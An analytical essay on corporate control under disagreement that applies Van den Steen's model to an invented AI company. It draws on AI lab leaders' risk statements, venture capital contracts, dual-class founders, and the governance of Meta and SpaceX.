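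Amodei's position suits Anthropic, because the company can keep building models and a slowdown that binds everyone would hurt it less than slowing down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October share-listing documents to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the industry. However, someone with no shares would take the same position if they believed that pausing alone hands the lead to a less careful company. A better test would be an enforceable slowdown that covered every rival and still cost Anthropic a great deal of money. If Amodei opposed it while still describing the danger in the same terms, financial interest would become the likelier explanation.

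In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers also favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. They may think the risk is high or give more weight to a possible catastrophe, but their answer alone doesn't show which.

### How much the companies could be worth

In late 2025 the leading AI companies were worth about $14.2 million per employee. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected that figure to reach $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists thought a bubble explained the high valuations and the rush to build data centers, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue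 greatly without more staff.

Investors have backed the second view with money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. But share prices reveal very little about how likely investors think catastrophe is. Suppose two investors agree that Plover's shares will be worth 100 unless AI causes human extinction, but one puts the chance of extinction at 20% and the other at 1%. They may pay the same price, because extinction would also destroy the value of houses, bonds and cash, so the shares are no worse than the alternatives. Prices are more informative about smaller disasters, which could bring lawsuits or regulation that hurt AI companies in particular.

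The listing documents are not a reliable guide to what investors believe either. Mowshowitz complains that they mention existential risk only briefly and play down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. That is evidence of how the company wanted to present itself to buyers of its shares, who may have believed something else.

### Leaders and officials

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Around the same time, OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

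A company leader's warning that the product could be catastrophic can advertise how powerful the product is or help the company influence the rules, even though it seems to go against the leader's own interest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that things go catastrophically wrong for civilization. Quartz read an essay he published in January 2026 partly as "a positioning statement". Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risk very small, and that Anthropic's existence reduces it. Those beliefs deserve more suspicion than the warning because they fit the company's interest closely.

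President Donald Trump took the opposite view the next day. Asked about a slowdown, he told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Either his doubts about the danger or the gains he sees for the United States in leading China would be enough reason to reject a slowdown, so we cannot tell from his refusal which one matters. The government's actions have been more cautious than these remarks. In June it had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Amodei says a later White House accord recommended outside evaluators across the industry.

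### Employees

Four days before the companies' announcements, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Klainerman (2026) cites higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

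Coxon and Hubinger are among the best examples of people acting on their beliefs against their own interests. Coxon gave up a job, and Hubinger criticized an employer in public. Employees also often own shares, which would lose value if their warnings led to strict limits. But they may have other motives, such as wanting the respect of colleagues who share their fears, and those who speak out are not a random sample of the staff.

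Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think researchers can fix the problem, and others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

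Employees gave Mills two complaints about their executives. Some fear executives will choose profit over safety, which is a conflict of interest. Others say executives are out of touch with how serious the risks have become, which suggests they lack information or interpret the same tests differently. Showing executives the test results might settle the second complaint, but it would not remove the conflict of interest.

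## Who should hold control when people disagree?

Economists first answered this question for people whose interests conflict. The best-known account is a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, explains it with a founder who receives 10% of a project's cash and also gets a private benefit worth 100, such as personal satisfaction or a better reputation, from keeping the project going. If closing the project would save 200, it should close, but only the investor would choose to close it, because the founder would gain 20 and lose 100. If closing would save only 80, the project should continue, and the founder would keep it going while the investor would still close it. Aghion and Bolton therefore give the investor control in events like the first and the founder control in events like the second, provided the investor can expect to recover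 the money invested. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that this result holds only under an additional condition. *A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (2026) still uses this logic, with the manager deciding after a good accounting report and the lender after a bad one.

Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that in the first version of his model with Aghion, the founder and the investor held different beliefs about which investments were best, with the founder usually more optimistic about risky ones. The founder kept control in the situations where they disagreed most and gave it up where they disagreed less. Other economists almost unanimously advised Aghion and Bolton to drop the differing beliefs, because the paper already departed from orthodoxy by assuming incomplete contracts.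 Aghion and Bolton replaced the differing beliefs with private benefits.

### A founder and an investor

Van den Steen (2010), in *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, builds a theory of control on differing priors. People in this model want control because they think their own decisions are better than other people's, so they would value it even if it brought no perks or prestige. They know they disagree, and nobody has private information, so hearing the other's opinion changes nobody's mind. Van den Steen studies how they should divide control rights and income rights.

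Plover, the invented AI company from the earlier example, must either release a new model now or wait. The project pays 100 if the company chooses correctly and nothing otherwise, perhaps because a faulty model would drive customers away and a late one would lose them to a rival. This time Mara, the founder, is the cautious one. She is 80% sure that waiting is right, while the investor is 70% sure that releasing is right.

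If Mara holds all the control and all the income, she waits, and she values the project at 80. If the investor holds everything, the investor releases the model and values the project at 70. If Mara keeps control but they split the income equally, her half is worth 40 to her. The investor thinks waiting has only a 30% chance of being right, so the other half is worth 15 to the investor, and the two stakes together are worth 55.

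Mara receives a share *a* of the income, and the investor receives the rest. She expects 80*a* if she decides and 20*a* if the investor does, so control is worth 60*a* to her. The investor expects 70(1 − *a*) from deciding and 30(1 − *a*) if Mara decides, so control is worth 40(1 − *a*) to the investor. Mara should decide when control is worth more to her, which is when 60*a* > 40(1 − *a*), or *a* > 0.4.

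| Mara's share of income | Value of both stakes if Mara decides | Value of both stakes if the investor decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 70 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 |
| 40% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 |
| 80% | 70 | 30 |
| 100% | 80 | 20 |

The totals are highest at the two ends, where one person has everything, and Mara's 80 is the higher of the two. This is Van den Steen's main result, that one person should hold all of a project's income and control. Different people may own different projects. If Plover also had to choose a chip supplier, and the investor was 90% sure of one supplier while Mara was 60% sure of another, the investor should own that project.

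In this model, the value of control to each person is their share of the income, times the amount at stake, times a measure of their conviction. That measure is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability they assign to being right. It is 0.6 for Mara and 0.4 for the investor. Control has no value to someone who has no share of the income or who thinks both options are equally likely to be right. It also has no value when both people favor the same option.

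By this measure, control by a founder with many votes but a small share of the income looks hard to justify. When Plover had 100 shares, Mara owned 20, and extra votes gave her control. Even if she were certain that waiting was right, control would be worth 20 to her and 32 to investors who held the other 80% of the income and were 70% sure that releasing was right. She would need about 29% of the income before her control could be justified. One defense of such founders is that investors chose them because they share the founders' beliefs, in which case the investors would not expect to lose anything by letting the founder decide.

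### What the totals measure

Mara and the investor cannot both be right about the odds, so their total of 55 is not a forecast of what Plover will earn. An impartial observer who thought waiting had a 60% chance of being right would expect the project to earn 60 under Mara's control, however she and the investor divided the income. Giving Mara all the income raises the total to 80 without improving the decision, because it moves income to the person who thinks more highly of that decision.

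The totals still affect decisions, because people act on their own estimates. If the project costs 60 to start, Mara would pay that for full ownership, but two people splitting the income equally would not be willing to pay 60 between them.

A more serious objection is that the rule rewards confidence even when it is unjustified. If Mara became 95% sure without seeing any new evidence, the share of income she would need to justify her control would fall from 40% to about 31%. In ordinary projects, competition limits overconfidence to some extent because overconfident owners lose their own money. That limit is weaker for choices a company makes only once, and AI developers face several such choices.

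### How each right attracts the other

If Mara has control and the income is split equally, the investor's half is worth 15 to the investor but 40 to Mara. She could buy it at any price in between, and both would believe they had gained. Income moves toward the person who has control because that person thinks more highly of the decisions that produce it.

People with a larger share of the income are also more likely to end up with control. If Mara had 80% of the income and the investor made the decision, the right to decide would be worth 48 to Mara and only 8 to the investor, so Mara would buy it. Van den Steen explains that people with a larger share of the income care more about the decision and also believe they would make it better.

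The two forces can also leave the project with the owner who values it less. If the investor starts with everything, the right to decide is worth nothing to Mara by itself, because she has no income for it to affect. The income alone is worth 20 to her and 70 to the investor, so she won't buy either right separately. Together the rights are worth 80 to her and 70 to the investor, but she has to buy both at once, for perhaps 75. A founder who gives up income and control a little at a time may therefore be unable to buy them back the same way.

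The sale at 75 also depends on nobody having private information. If the investor suspected that Mara had seen unpublished test results, the investor might take an offer of 75 as a sign that the project was worth more and refuse to sell.

### Scarce evidence makes control worth more

Uncertainty raises the value of control when it lets people hold confident, opposing views, but lowers it when it makes them doubt themselves. If Mara's confidence in waiting fell from 80% to 55%, control over a project she fully owned would be worth 10 to her instead of 60. Van den Steen's claim is about the first effect, where fundamental uncertainty about a question increases disagreement.

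The difference shows up when Plover can test the model before deciding. Suppose the test points to the right choice 90% of the time. If it favors waiting, Mara becomes 97% sure that waiting is right, and the investor's estimate rises from 30% to 79%. If it favors releasing, the investor becomes 95% sure that releasing is right, and Mara becomes about 69% sure. They agree on the choice after either result, so neither would pay anything for control.

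If a test is right only 60% of the time, Mara and the investor will still disagree after seeing the result. If the result favors releasing, Mara is still 73% sure that waiting is right. If it favors waiting, the investor is still 61% sure that releasing is right. Control keeps most of its value to the person whose view the result contradicts, and becomes more valuable to the other.

The most important questions for a frontier AI developer probably resemble the second case. Engineers can measure how often a model writes working code, so a dispute about that shouldn't last long, but they have no comparable test of how a much more capable model would behave after release. The theory therefore predicts that people will fight hardest for control over the decisions that evidence is least able to settle. With better tests, it would matter less who won control.

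*Uncertainty, Disagreement, and Allocation of Control in Firms* traces disagreement between insiders and outsiders to uncertainty that they cannot reduce to known probabilities. In this model, outsiders should have strong powers over a company when its existing business is either very small or very large compared with its opportunities for growth, and weaker powers in between. The best arrangement therefore changes as a company grows, even if its owners stay the same.

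### Pay can make people less obedient

An owner rarely carries out every decision alone. Theo, an engineer at Plover, shares the investor's view and is 70% sure that releasing is right. Mara orders him to wait. He could disobey, for instance by giving customers early access, but that would risk his job, and he counts that risk as a loss of 5.

If Theo gets a bonus of 10 when the project succeeds, he expects 7 from releasing the model and 3 from waiting, as Mara has ordered. He would gain 4 and lose 5 by disobeying her, so he obeys. If Mara doubles the bonus to 20, he would gain 8 and still lose 5, so he releases the model. The larger bonus makes him care more about success, and he thinks Mara's order makes success less likely.

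Van den Steen (2010), in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, uses this effect to explain how firms are organized. When people openly disagree, a manager gains authority over employees if the firm owns the assets and gives employees only weak financial incentives. Employees who cannot take the firm's equipment with them have more to lose from dismissal, and employees with small bonuses have less reason to resist an order they think is wrong. Both conditions hold only weakly at an AI developer that pays its researchers largely in shares and whose rivals would give them just as many chips.

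The usual advice about pay is the opposite. If an employee or chief executive wants something other than profit, owners can bring their goals closer together by giving them a larger share of the profit. Whether this works depends on why the person is resisting. A second founder, Lena, shares the investor's beliefs but gets a private benefit worth 50 from waiting, perhaps because she wants to finish her own research first. With a share *a* of the income, she expects 70*a* from releasing and 30*a* + 50 from waiting, so she prefers waiting by 50 − 40*a*. Mara, who has no private benefit, prefers waiting by 60*a*.

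When each founder receives half the income, both prefer waiting by exactly 30, so a board that wants to release the model cannot tell them apart by how hard they resist. Bolton makes a similar point in general terms: a suitable private benefit can always stand in for a difference of opinion, although the reverse is not always true. But if the board raises each founder's share to 90%, Lena's preference for waiting falls to 14 and Mara's rises to 54. More income weakens resistance that comes from a conflict of interest but strengthens resistance that comes from a disagreement, so a board that misjudges the cause of a dispute can make it worse by trying to buy cooperation.

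Incentives do not have this effect in every model. In *Uncertainty, Contracting, and Beliefs in Organizations*, Dicks and Fulghieri (2020) study a headquarters that pays division managers to work hard. There too, uncertainty creates the disagreement, and headquarters can reduce the disagreement with contracts that protect managers against the uncertainty. The model helps to explain why firms that face more uncertainty often pay in shares. The results differ because Theo's opinion stays fixed whatever his contract, while the managers' opinions respond to theirs. If AI researchers are like Theo, large grants of shares make them harder to overrule.

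### Persuading instead of ordering

Mara could also try to change Theo's mind. *Authority versus Persuasion* (Van den Steen, 2008) models a manager who can pay for new evidence, give an order that is costly to disobey, or do both. As in Che and Kartik's model, each side expects new evidence to support its own view. With the test that is right 60% of the time, Mara sees a 56% chance it will point to waiting, and Theo sees a 54% chance it will point to releasing.

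When Theo's bonus is 20, neither an order to wait nor a test result that favors waiting is enough on its own to stop him from releasing, but the two together are. The test result lowers his confidence in releasing from 70% to 61%, so disobeying the order would gain him only about 4.3, and he obeys.

When his bonus is 10, he would obey without a test, so running one is a risk for Mara. If the test points to releasing, his confidence rises to 78% and his gain from disobeying rises to about 5.6, which is more than the 5 he loses by disobeying. Mara would then lose existing authority by trying to persuade him, so a manager in this position has a reason to avoid evidence.

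Relying on orders can reduce effort, however. In Van den Steen's model, effort is more valuable on a project that is on the right course, so employees work harder when they believe in the decision. Theo gives waiting a 30% chance of being right. If a test raises this to 39%, he works about 30% harder on the delayed model. Managers therefore rely more on persuasion when a project needs a lot of effort, and they rely less on orders if those orders were already strong enough to secure obedience. The result would probably reverse for work that corrects mistakes, which is most valuable when the decision was wrong. Safety research at a company that releases too early may be an example.

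A manager can avoid the problem by hiring people who already agree. The manager then gets both obedience and effort, but fewer people would notice if the manager were wrong.

### A founder without money

Mara can buy the whole project for 75 only if she has 75. Most founders go to investors because they don't have that kind of money.

Suppose the project costs 40 to start and Mara has no money. If she insists on control, the investor thinks even the entire income is worth only 30, and refuses to fund it. If the investor takes both the income and the control, the project is worth 70 to the investor, who can pay the 40 and give Mara up to 30 for the idea. One person still owns the whole project, as the theory recommends, but the owner is the person with the money instead of the person who values the project more. Hart describes the founder under such a contract as a paid employee with no formal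 authority.

Mara would do better to find an investor who agrees with her. That investor would value the income at 80 under her control and would provide the 40 in return for half of it. She would keep the right to decide and a half share that she values at 40, which equals her expected gain if she had paid for the project herself. Founders with little money and unusual beliefs therefore have a strong reason to look for investors who share those beliefs, and founder and investor may then make the same mistake.

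Aghion and Bolton's result also depends on the founder's lack of money. In Hart's example, an investor who wants to save 200 by closing the project can pay the founder between 80 and 180 to agree. When the investor has control and closing would save only 80, the founder would have to offer at least 72 to keep the project going. The founder has no cash, and cannot hand over satisfaction or reputation instead. *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture notes by Goldstein, covers the opposite case, in which the founder has control. Bargaining then always leads to the right decision, but the founder keeps the gains from it, and the investor may not recover the original outlay.

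### Dislike of risk

So far Mara and the investor have cared only about averages. Someone whose whole fortune depends on one project would usually accept less in exchange for certainty.

A simple way to include this is to subtract 40 times the square of each person's share of the income. If Mara owns everything, the project is then worth 80 − 40 = 40 to her. If she keeps control and sells a fifth of the income, her stake is worth 38.4 to her, and the investor's is worth 4.4 to the investor. The total rises to 42.8, so some separation of income from control now makes sense. That separation is limited, though, because the investor still thinks Mara is making the wrong decision and pays little for the shares.

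The answer changes more if only Mara dislikes the risk. An investor with money in hundreds of companies may hardly notice the loss of one, and would still value full ownership at 70. Every arrangement that leaves Mara in control is worth less than 50, so the investor should own the project, even though Mara is more confident about it.

An investor's other holdings can also matter. *Uncertainty, Disagreement, and Allocation of Control in Firms* finds that outsiders with varied holdings want stronger powers over a company's managers, while outsiders who have invested heavily in similar companies accept weaker ones. By that reasoning, a fund that holds mostly AI companies would interfere less than a diversified pension fund. The finding also makes disagreement harder to separate from financial interest, because how much control people want depends partly on what they own.

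### Several linked decisions

Real companies make many decisions and often cannot reallocate income to suit each one. Van den Steen finds that, when it is already settled who gets the income, the same person should tend to control decisions that complement each other, while different people should tend to control decisions that can substitute for each other.

Suppose Mara and the investor split Plover's income equally, and Plover faces two decisions. On each, Mara is 80% sure that one option is right and the investor is 70% sure that the other is, and both treat the decisions as unrelated. In the first case, the decisions are how to train Plover's model and how to protect it from thieves, and Plover earns 100 only if it gets both right. In the second case, the decisions are how to design two safeguards. Either safeguard, if designed right, would prevent a fault that would ruin the product,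 so Plover earns 100 if it gets at least one right.

| Total value of both stakes | Mara decides both | Investor decides both | Each decides one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both decisions must be right | 36.5 | 26.5 | 18.5 |
| One right decision is enough | 73.5 | 63.5 | 81.5 |

Dividing the two decisions is the worst arrangement when both must be right, because each person expects the other to spoil the project. It is the best when one right decision is enough, because each person is sure that at least one safeguard will be handled well. If the income could also be transferred, giving everything to Mara would again produce the highest totals, 64 in the first case and 96 in the second.

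Some of an AI developer's decisions depend on each other, while others benefit from being made independently. A careful release plan does little good if someone steals the model first, which is an argument against giving control of security and release to bodies that disagree. But a company that wants several independent checks on a dangerous ability has a reason to let people with different beliefs design them.

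### People outside the bargain

These totals count only what Mara and the investor expect to receive. The trustee who elects three of Plover's five directors has no share of the profit, so by the same arithmetic control is worth nothing to the trustee, however sure the trustee is that a release would be a mistake. Mara or the investor could offer a small sum for the trustee's control, and the sale would count as an improvement in the model. This conclusion assumes that a wrong decision costs the company 100 and harms nobody else. If a release could also injure people who own no part of Plover, neither 60*a* nor 40(1 − *a*) includes their losses, and it no longer follows that one owner should have everything.

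## Does disagreement shape who controls companies in practice?

Economists can look up who holds a company's votes and income, but they can rarely see what its owners believe. They therefore test whether disagreement shapes control by comparing companies where people probably disagree a lot with companies where they probably agree. People tend to disagree most about new and untested businesses, which are also the ones where a founder could most easily take advantage of investors. Much of the evidence could therefore mean either that disagreement shapes control or that this risk does.

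### What venture capitalists ask for

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms led in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999. If the founders met all their targets, the venture capitalists had a claim to 47% of the average company's value, the founders to 31%, and employees and other investors to the rest. The contracts divided control separately from income:

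| Who has a majority | Board seats | Votes if founders meet their targets | Votes if they miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capitalists | 25% of investments | 53% | 69% |
| Founders | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| Neither | 61% | 24% | 19% |

One contract gave the investors voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed level. Another gave them a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. But under 95% of the contracts, investors lost their special rights if the company listed on a stock exchange at a high enough price, typically three times what they had paid.

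Venture capitalists were almost 30% more likely to have voting control when a company had no revenue yet, and 20% less likely when its founder had already built a company that went public or was bought by a public company. Kaplan and Stromberg read these patterns as support for Aghion and Bolton's model, in which investors need more control when the founder's interests may differ from theirs. Disagreement would explain the patterns about as well, because there is little evidence to settle an argument about a company without revenue, and a founder's past success gives investors a reason to trust the founder's judgment.

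Investors who held control were also more likely to make the founder's shares depend on hitting targets. This makes sense as a way to get founders to work harder, but it also makes sense if the two sides disagree about whether the founder will succeed. A founder who is sure of hitting the target values the promised shares highly, while a doubtful investor expects never to hand them over. The pay terms therefore don't settle whether disagreement shaped control either.

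The boards do not fit Van den Steen's conclusion that one person should hold all of a project's control and income. On most of them, neither founders nor investors had a majority, and directors approved by both held the deciding votes. Founders did not own everything because they lacked the money, but that does not explain why the investors who supplied it so often did not have a board majority.

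### Founders who accept less money

Noam Wasserman's 2017 article *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* compared 6,130 American startups by whether their founders still held the chief executive's job and controlled the board. Valuations were 17% to 22% lower for each of these forms of control that founders kept. Wasserman argues that founders need other people's money and skills to build a valuable company, and usually have to give up control to get them.

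A founder who accepts a lower valuation to keep control may believe that the investors' plan is wrong and the valuation a mistake, or may simply enjoy being in charge. Either motive would lead to the same choice, so conflicting interests explain the result as well as disagreement does. Founders' control may not even be what lowers the valuations. Investors compete to fund the most promising companies and may take over their boards as they do so, which could leave founders in control more often at companies that would be valued lower anyway.

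### Avoiding investors who may disagree

A founder can also try to choose who gets a vote. *The Entrepreneur's Choice between Private and Public Ownership* (Boot, Gopalan and Thakor, 2006) models a manager who needs freedom to make decisions but has to pay more for capital to get it. Investors like shares they can sell easily, so a stock exchange listing makes capital cheaper. But listing also subjects the company to standard governance rules, which may give the manager less freedom than the manager and a private investor would have agreed on.

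*Market Liquidity, Investor Participation and Managerial Autonomy*, by the same three economists, adds that a listed company cannot choose its future shareholders. Investors who support a manager today may sell to people who don't. The model predicts that companies will leave the stock market when their share prices are low and volatile. In the United States, 86 companies delisted in 2000 and 262 in 2003, after share prices had fallen sharply. However, a 2002 law had also made it more expensive to be listed. Both papers present theories and do not test them against data.

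Managers might also go private to escape scrutiny of their perks. In Boot and colleagues' model, as with Plover's founders, a larger shareholding reduces managers' incentive to take perks but doesn't resolve their disagreements with investors. If managers with very large shareholdings still paid a high price to avoid outside investors, disagreement would explain their choice better than perks would.

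Amy Dittmar and Anjan Thakor tested a related idea in their 2007 article *Why Do Firms Issue Equity?* Companies often sell new shares when their share prices are high. *The Debt-Equity Choice* (2006), SmartEconomist's summary of an earlier version of the article, describes this as a puzzle for standard theory. Dittmar and Thakor suggest that a high price signals that investors share the manager's view of future projects and will not interfere. When investors are skeptical, the manager borrows instead, because lenders do not get a vote.

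Dittmar and Thakor measured agreement partly by whether the company's profits had met analysts' forecasts and partly by how closely the analysts agreed with each other. Companies with more agreement were more likely to issue shares. Managers who thought their company's shares were overpriced would also sell them, at the buyers' expense, but agreement helped to explain share sales even after Dittmar and Thakor allowed for this motive. This supports the disagreement explanation only modestly, because good profits could also cause investors to overprice the shares.

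### Shareholders who lose a vote and sell

Ownership also changes after shareholders disagree. *When Shareholders Disagree* (Li, Maug and Schwartz-Ziv, 2021) matched the votes of 243 American mutual funds with their daily trades from February 2010 to September 2011, covering 12,794 pairs of a fund and a shareholder meeting. Funds were more likely to reduce their holdings if the majority had voted against them on at least one proposal. This was true whether the fund had sided with management or against it, and whether or not the vote was close.

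Across the market, average daily trading from the day of the meeting to ten trading days later was 16.5% higher than before the vote. Trading was heavy even when prices hardly moved, as one would expect if optimists were buying from pessimists. If the funds had differed only in their information, those that lost the vote should have learned from the result and moved toward the majority's view.

Other economists dispute that last step. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Shareholder's Dilemma* (2019) describes a model in which a vote only imperfectly reveals shareholders' private information, so a shareholder whose information pointed against the winning side still thinks the new price is too high and sells. *Public Information as a Source of Disagreement Among Shareholders*, by Bouton, Llorentesaguer and colleagues, also shows that trading can rise after a public event among shareholders with the same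 preferences and opinions. Li and colleagues themselves find signs that shareholders learn from each other as well as disagree.

The usual conflict of interest, between managers and shareholders, doesn't explain the funds' behavior well, because funds that had supported management also sold when they lost a vote. Conflicts among shareholders are harder to rule out. Some shareholders may care about things other than profit, and Levit, Malenko and Maug (2019), in *Trading and Shareholder Voting*, point out that a shareholder who plans to buy more may prefer decisions that lower the price. These sales are still some of the best evidence that disagreement affects who owns companies. They can also leave the remaining shareholders more united without anybody changing their mind, with fewer critics to vote against the next decision.

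### The case for a founder's vision

Founders with extra votes do not have to worry about losing to such a majority. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025, or 41%. Of the 31 technology companies, 15 were dual-class. From 1980 to 2025, only about 10% of listings were dual-class.

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend such founders in a 2016 article, *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They argue that founders want control so they can pursue a business idea that they sincerely believe will earn unusually high returns, but whose value investors cannot see or do not accept. The idea may look like a failure for years before it pays off, and investors who could dismiss the founder might do so before then. If the idea works, investors share the profit, whereas a founder who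 takes an excessive salary or sells the company something at an inflated price benefits at their expense.

Goshen and Hamdani therefore see founder control as part of a bargain in which founders get lasting power over business decisions and investors get legal protection against founders who use that power to enrich themselves. On this view, courts should be strict about a founder's own dealings with the company but not interfere with its strategy.

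Elon Musk gave a similar reason for wanting more control of Tesla, the carmaker he runs, which has only one class of shares. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) quotes him telling investors in 2025 that he was uncomfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted". Such statements are weak evidence, because a founder who wanted control for the prestige would also have good reason to talk about vision.

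### What founders do with their extra votes

Adams and Ferreira review the evidence on both sides. The critics' main support comes from Masulis, Wang and Xie, who studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. On average, insiders held 67% of the votes and 39% of the income. At companies where this gap was wider, chief executives earned more, share prices reacted worse to acquisitions, and outside shareholders put a lower value on the company's cash.

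Conflicting interests explain the higher pay better than disagreement does. Either could explain the other two results, since shareholders who think the founder's plans are wrong will also dislike the acquisitions and expect the cash to be wasted. Adams and Ferreira also point out that the study did not separate the effect of having many votes from the effect of having little income.

Adams and Ferreira examined 3,290 American listings from 2000 to 2025 and found no clear evidence that the extra votes at dual-class companies help founders stay longer as chief executive, as they should if founders mainly wanted to keep their jobs. Founders who stepped down did so an average of 5.2 years after listing at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at others. Among companies still listed after seven years, 75% of founders at dual-class companies had kept the job, compared with 67% at others.

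Aran, Broughman and Pollman matched 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. In both groups, about 7% of chief executives left each year for reasons other than a sale or delisting. But buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies, compared with 32% of the others. Extra votes therefore seem more useful for blocking takeovers than for stopping a board from replacing the chief executive. Founders could still take private benefits in other forms, and they can keep their votes after leaving the top job.

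The value of founder control also seems to fade. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared 563 pairs of similar dual-class and single-class companies. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies were worth about 14% more relative to their assets. By the seventh year, this premium had turned into a discount. Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of votes and their share of income had widened.

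Kim and Michaely found something similar in share price reactions, using data on 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. Share prices rose by about 3.5% when young companies announced a move to unequal votes, but fell when mature companies did. Returning to equal votes raised prices by 4.4% at mature companies and had no effect at young ones. Yet only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had returned to equal votes by the end of that period.

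Disagreement can fade once a business has proved itself, because the founder's special insight then has less to add. Conflict can also grow as founders sell shares, since they then bear less of the cost of their perks. The widening gap between votes and income seems to favor the second explanation, but under Van den Steen's rule even an honest founder who sells most of their shares should give up control.

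Investors have nonetheless done well from dual-class technology companies. According to Ritter, dual-class technology companies listed from 1980 to 2024 beat comparable companies by an average of 18.6 percentage points in the three years after their first day of trading, while single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. Outside technology, both groups trailed, by 12.1 and 13.8 points respectively. The good returns do not show that founders' extra votes improved the companies, because buyers who expect a founder to waste money can pay less for the shares at the start. The most attractive companies may also be the ones whose founders can demand extra votes.

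Founders have become better able to make such demands. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, and they attribute the rise to the growing supply of private capital. Founders could have used their stronger position to ask for a higher price instead, so their asking for control shows that they value it. It doesn't show whether they value it for the sake of their vision or for their own benefit.

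### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta as Facebook, has about 61% of its votes. *Meta AGM Results*, by Corpgov, puts his votes at 3.42 billion, citing the company's 2026 proxy statement, and the figures in Meta (2026), a filing on that year's shareholder meeting, imply a total of about 5.62 billion. He has this majority because most of his shares carry ten votes each, but he owns only about 13% of the company and so gets a small fraction of its income. By Van den Steen's rule, even if Zuckerberg were certain he was right, he should decide only when the other shareholders are less than about 57% sure that he is wrong.

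At the meeting in May 2026, Zuckerberg set out plans for AI agents, AI hardware and AI in Meta's apps, and shareholders rejected every outside proposal, as Barchart (2026) reports. Removing his votes changes some of the results:

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 80% |
| Change the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 78% |
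| Publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 59% |
| Oversee the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 30% |
| Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |

The estimates assume that Zuckerberg voted against each proposal and that all shares present were voted. If some were not, the true figures would be somewhat higher.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta prevented the other shareholders from getting more say over the company, including an annual vote on executive pay. The next pay vote is due in 2028, according to PRI's *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His control probably did not prevent them from restraining Meta's AI work, because most of them do not seem to have wanted the proposed restraints. Those who disliked his AI plans may already have sold their shares, as the mutual funds did.

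Meta is also the kind of company in which founder control tends to lose its value. It listed in 2012, and Zuckerberg's share of the votes exceeds his share of the income by about 48 percentage points. In the companies that Cremers and colleagues studied, the average gap after eight years was 23 points. If Zuckerberg's judgment got worse, the other shareholders could not replace him, though averages from other companies cannot show that it has.

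### SpaceX

Musk has a larger share of both the votes and the income at SpaceX than Zuckerberg has at Meta. SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI developer, xAI, earlier in 2026 and went public in June at a value of $1.77 trillion. The amended prospectus gave Musk more than 82% of the votes after the offering, down from 85.1% in the first version, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). He is entitled to about 42% of the income. If Musk were certain of his plans, he would decide under Van den Steen's rule unless the other investors were more than about 86% sure that he was wrong, so the case for his control is much stronger than the case for Zuckerberg's.

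SpaceX told investors that Musk would elect a majority of the board through his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of those shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk therefore cannot be removed against his will while he controls the Class B vote.

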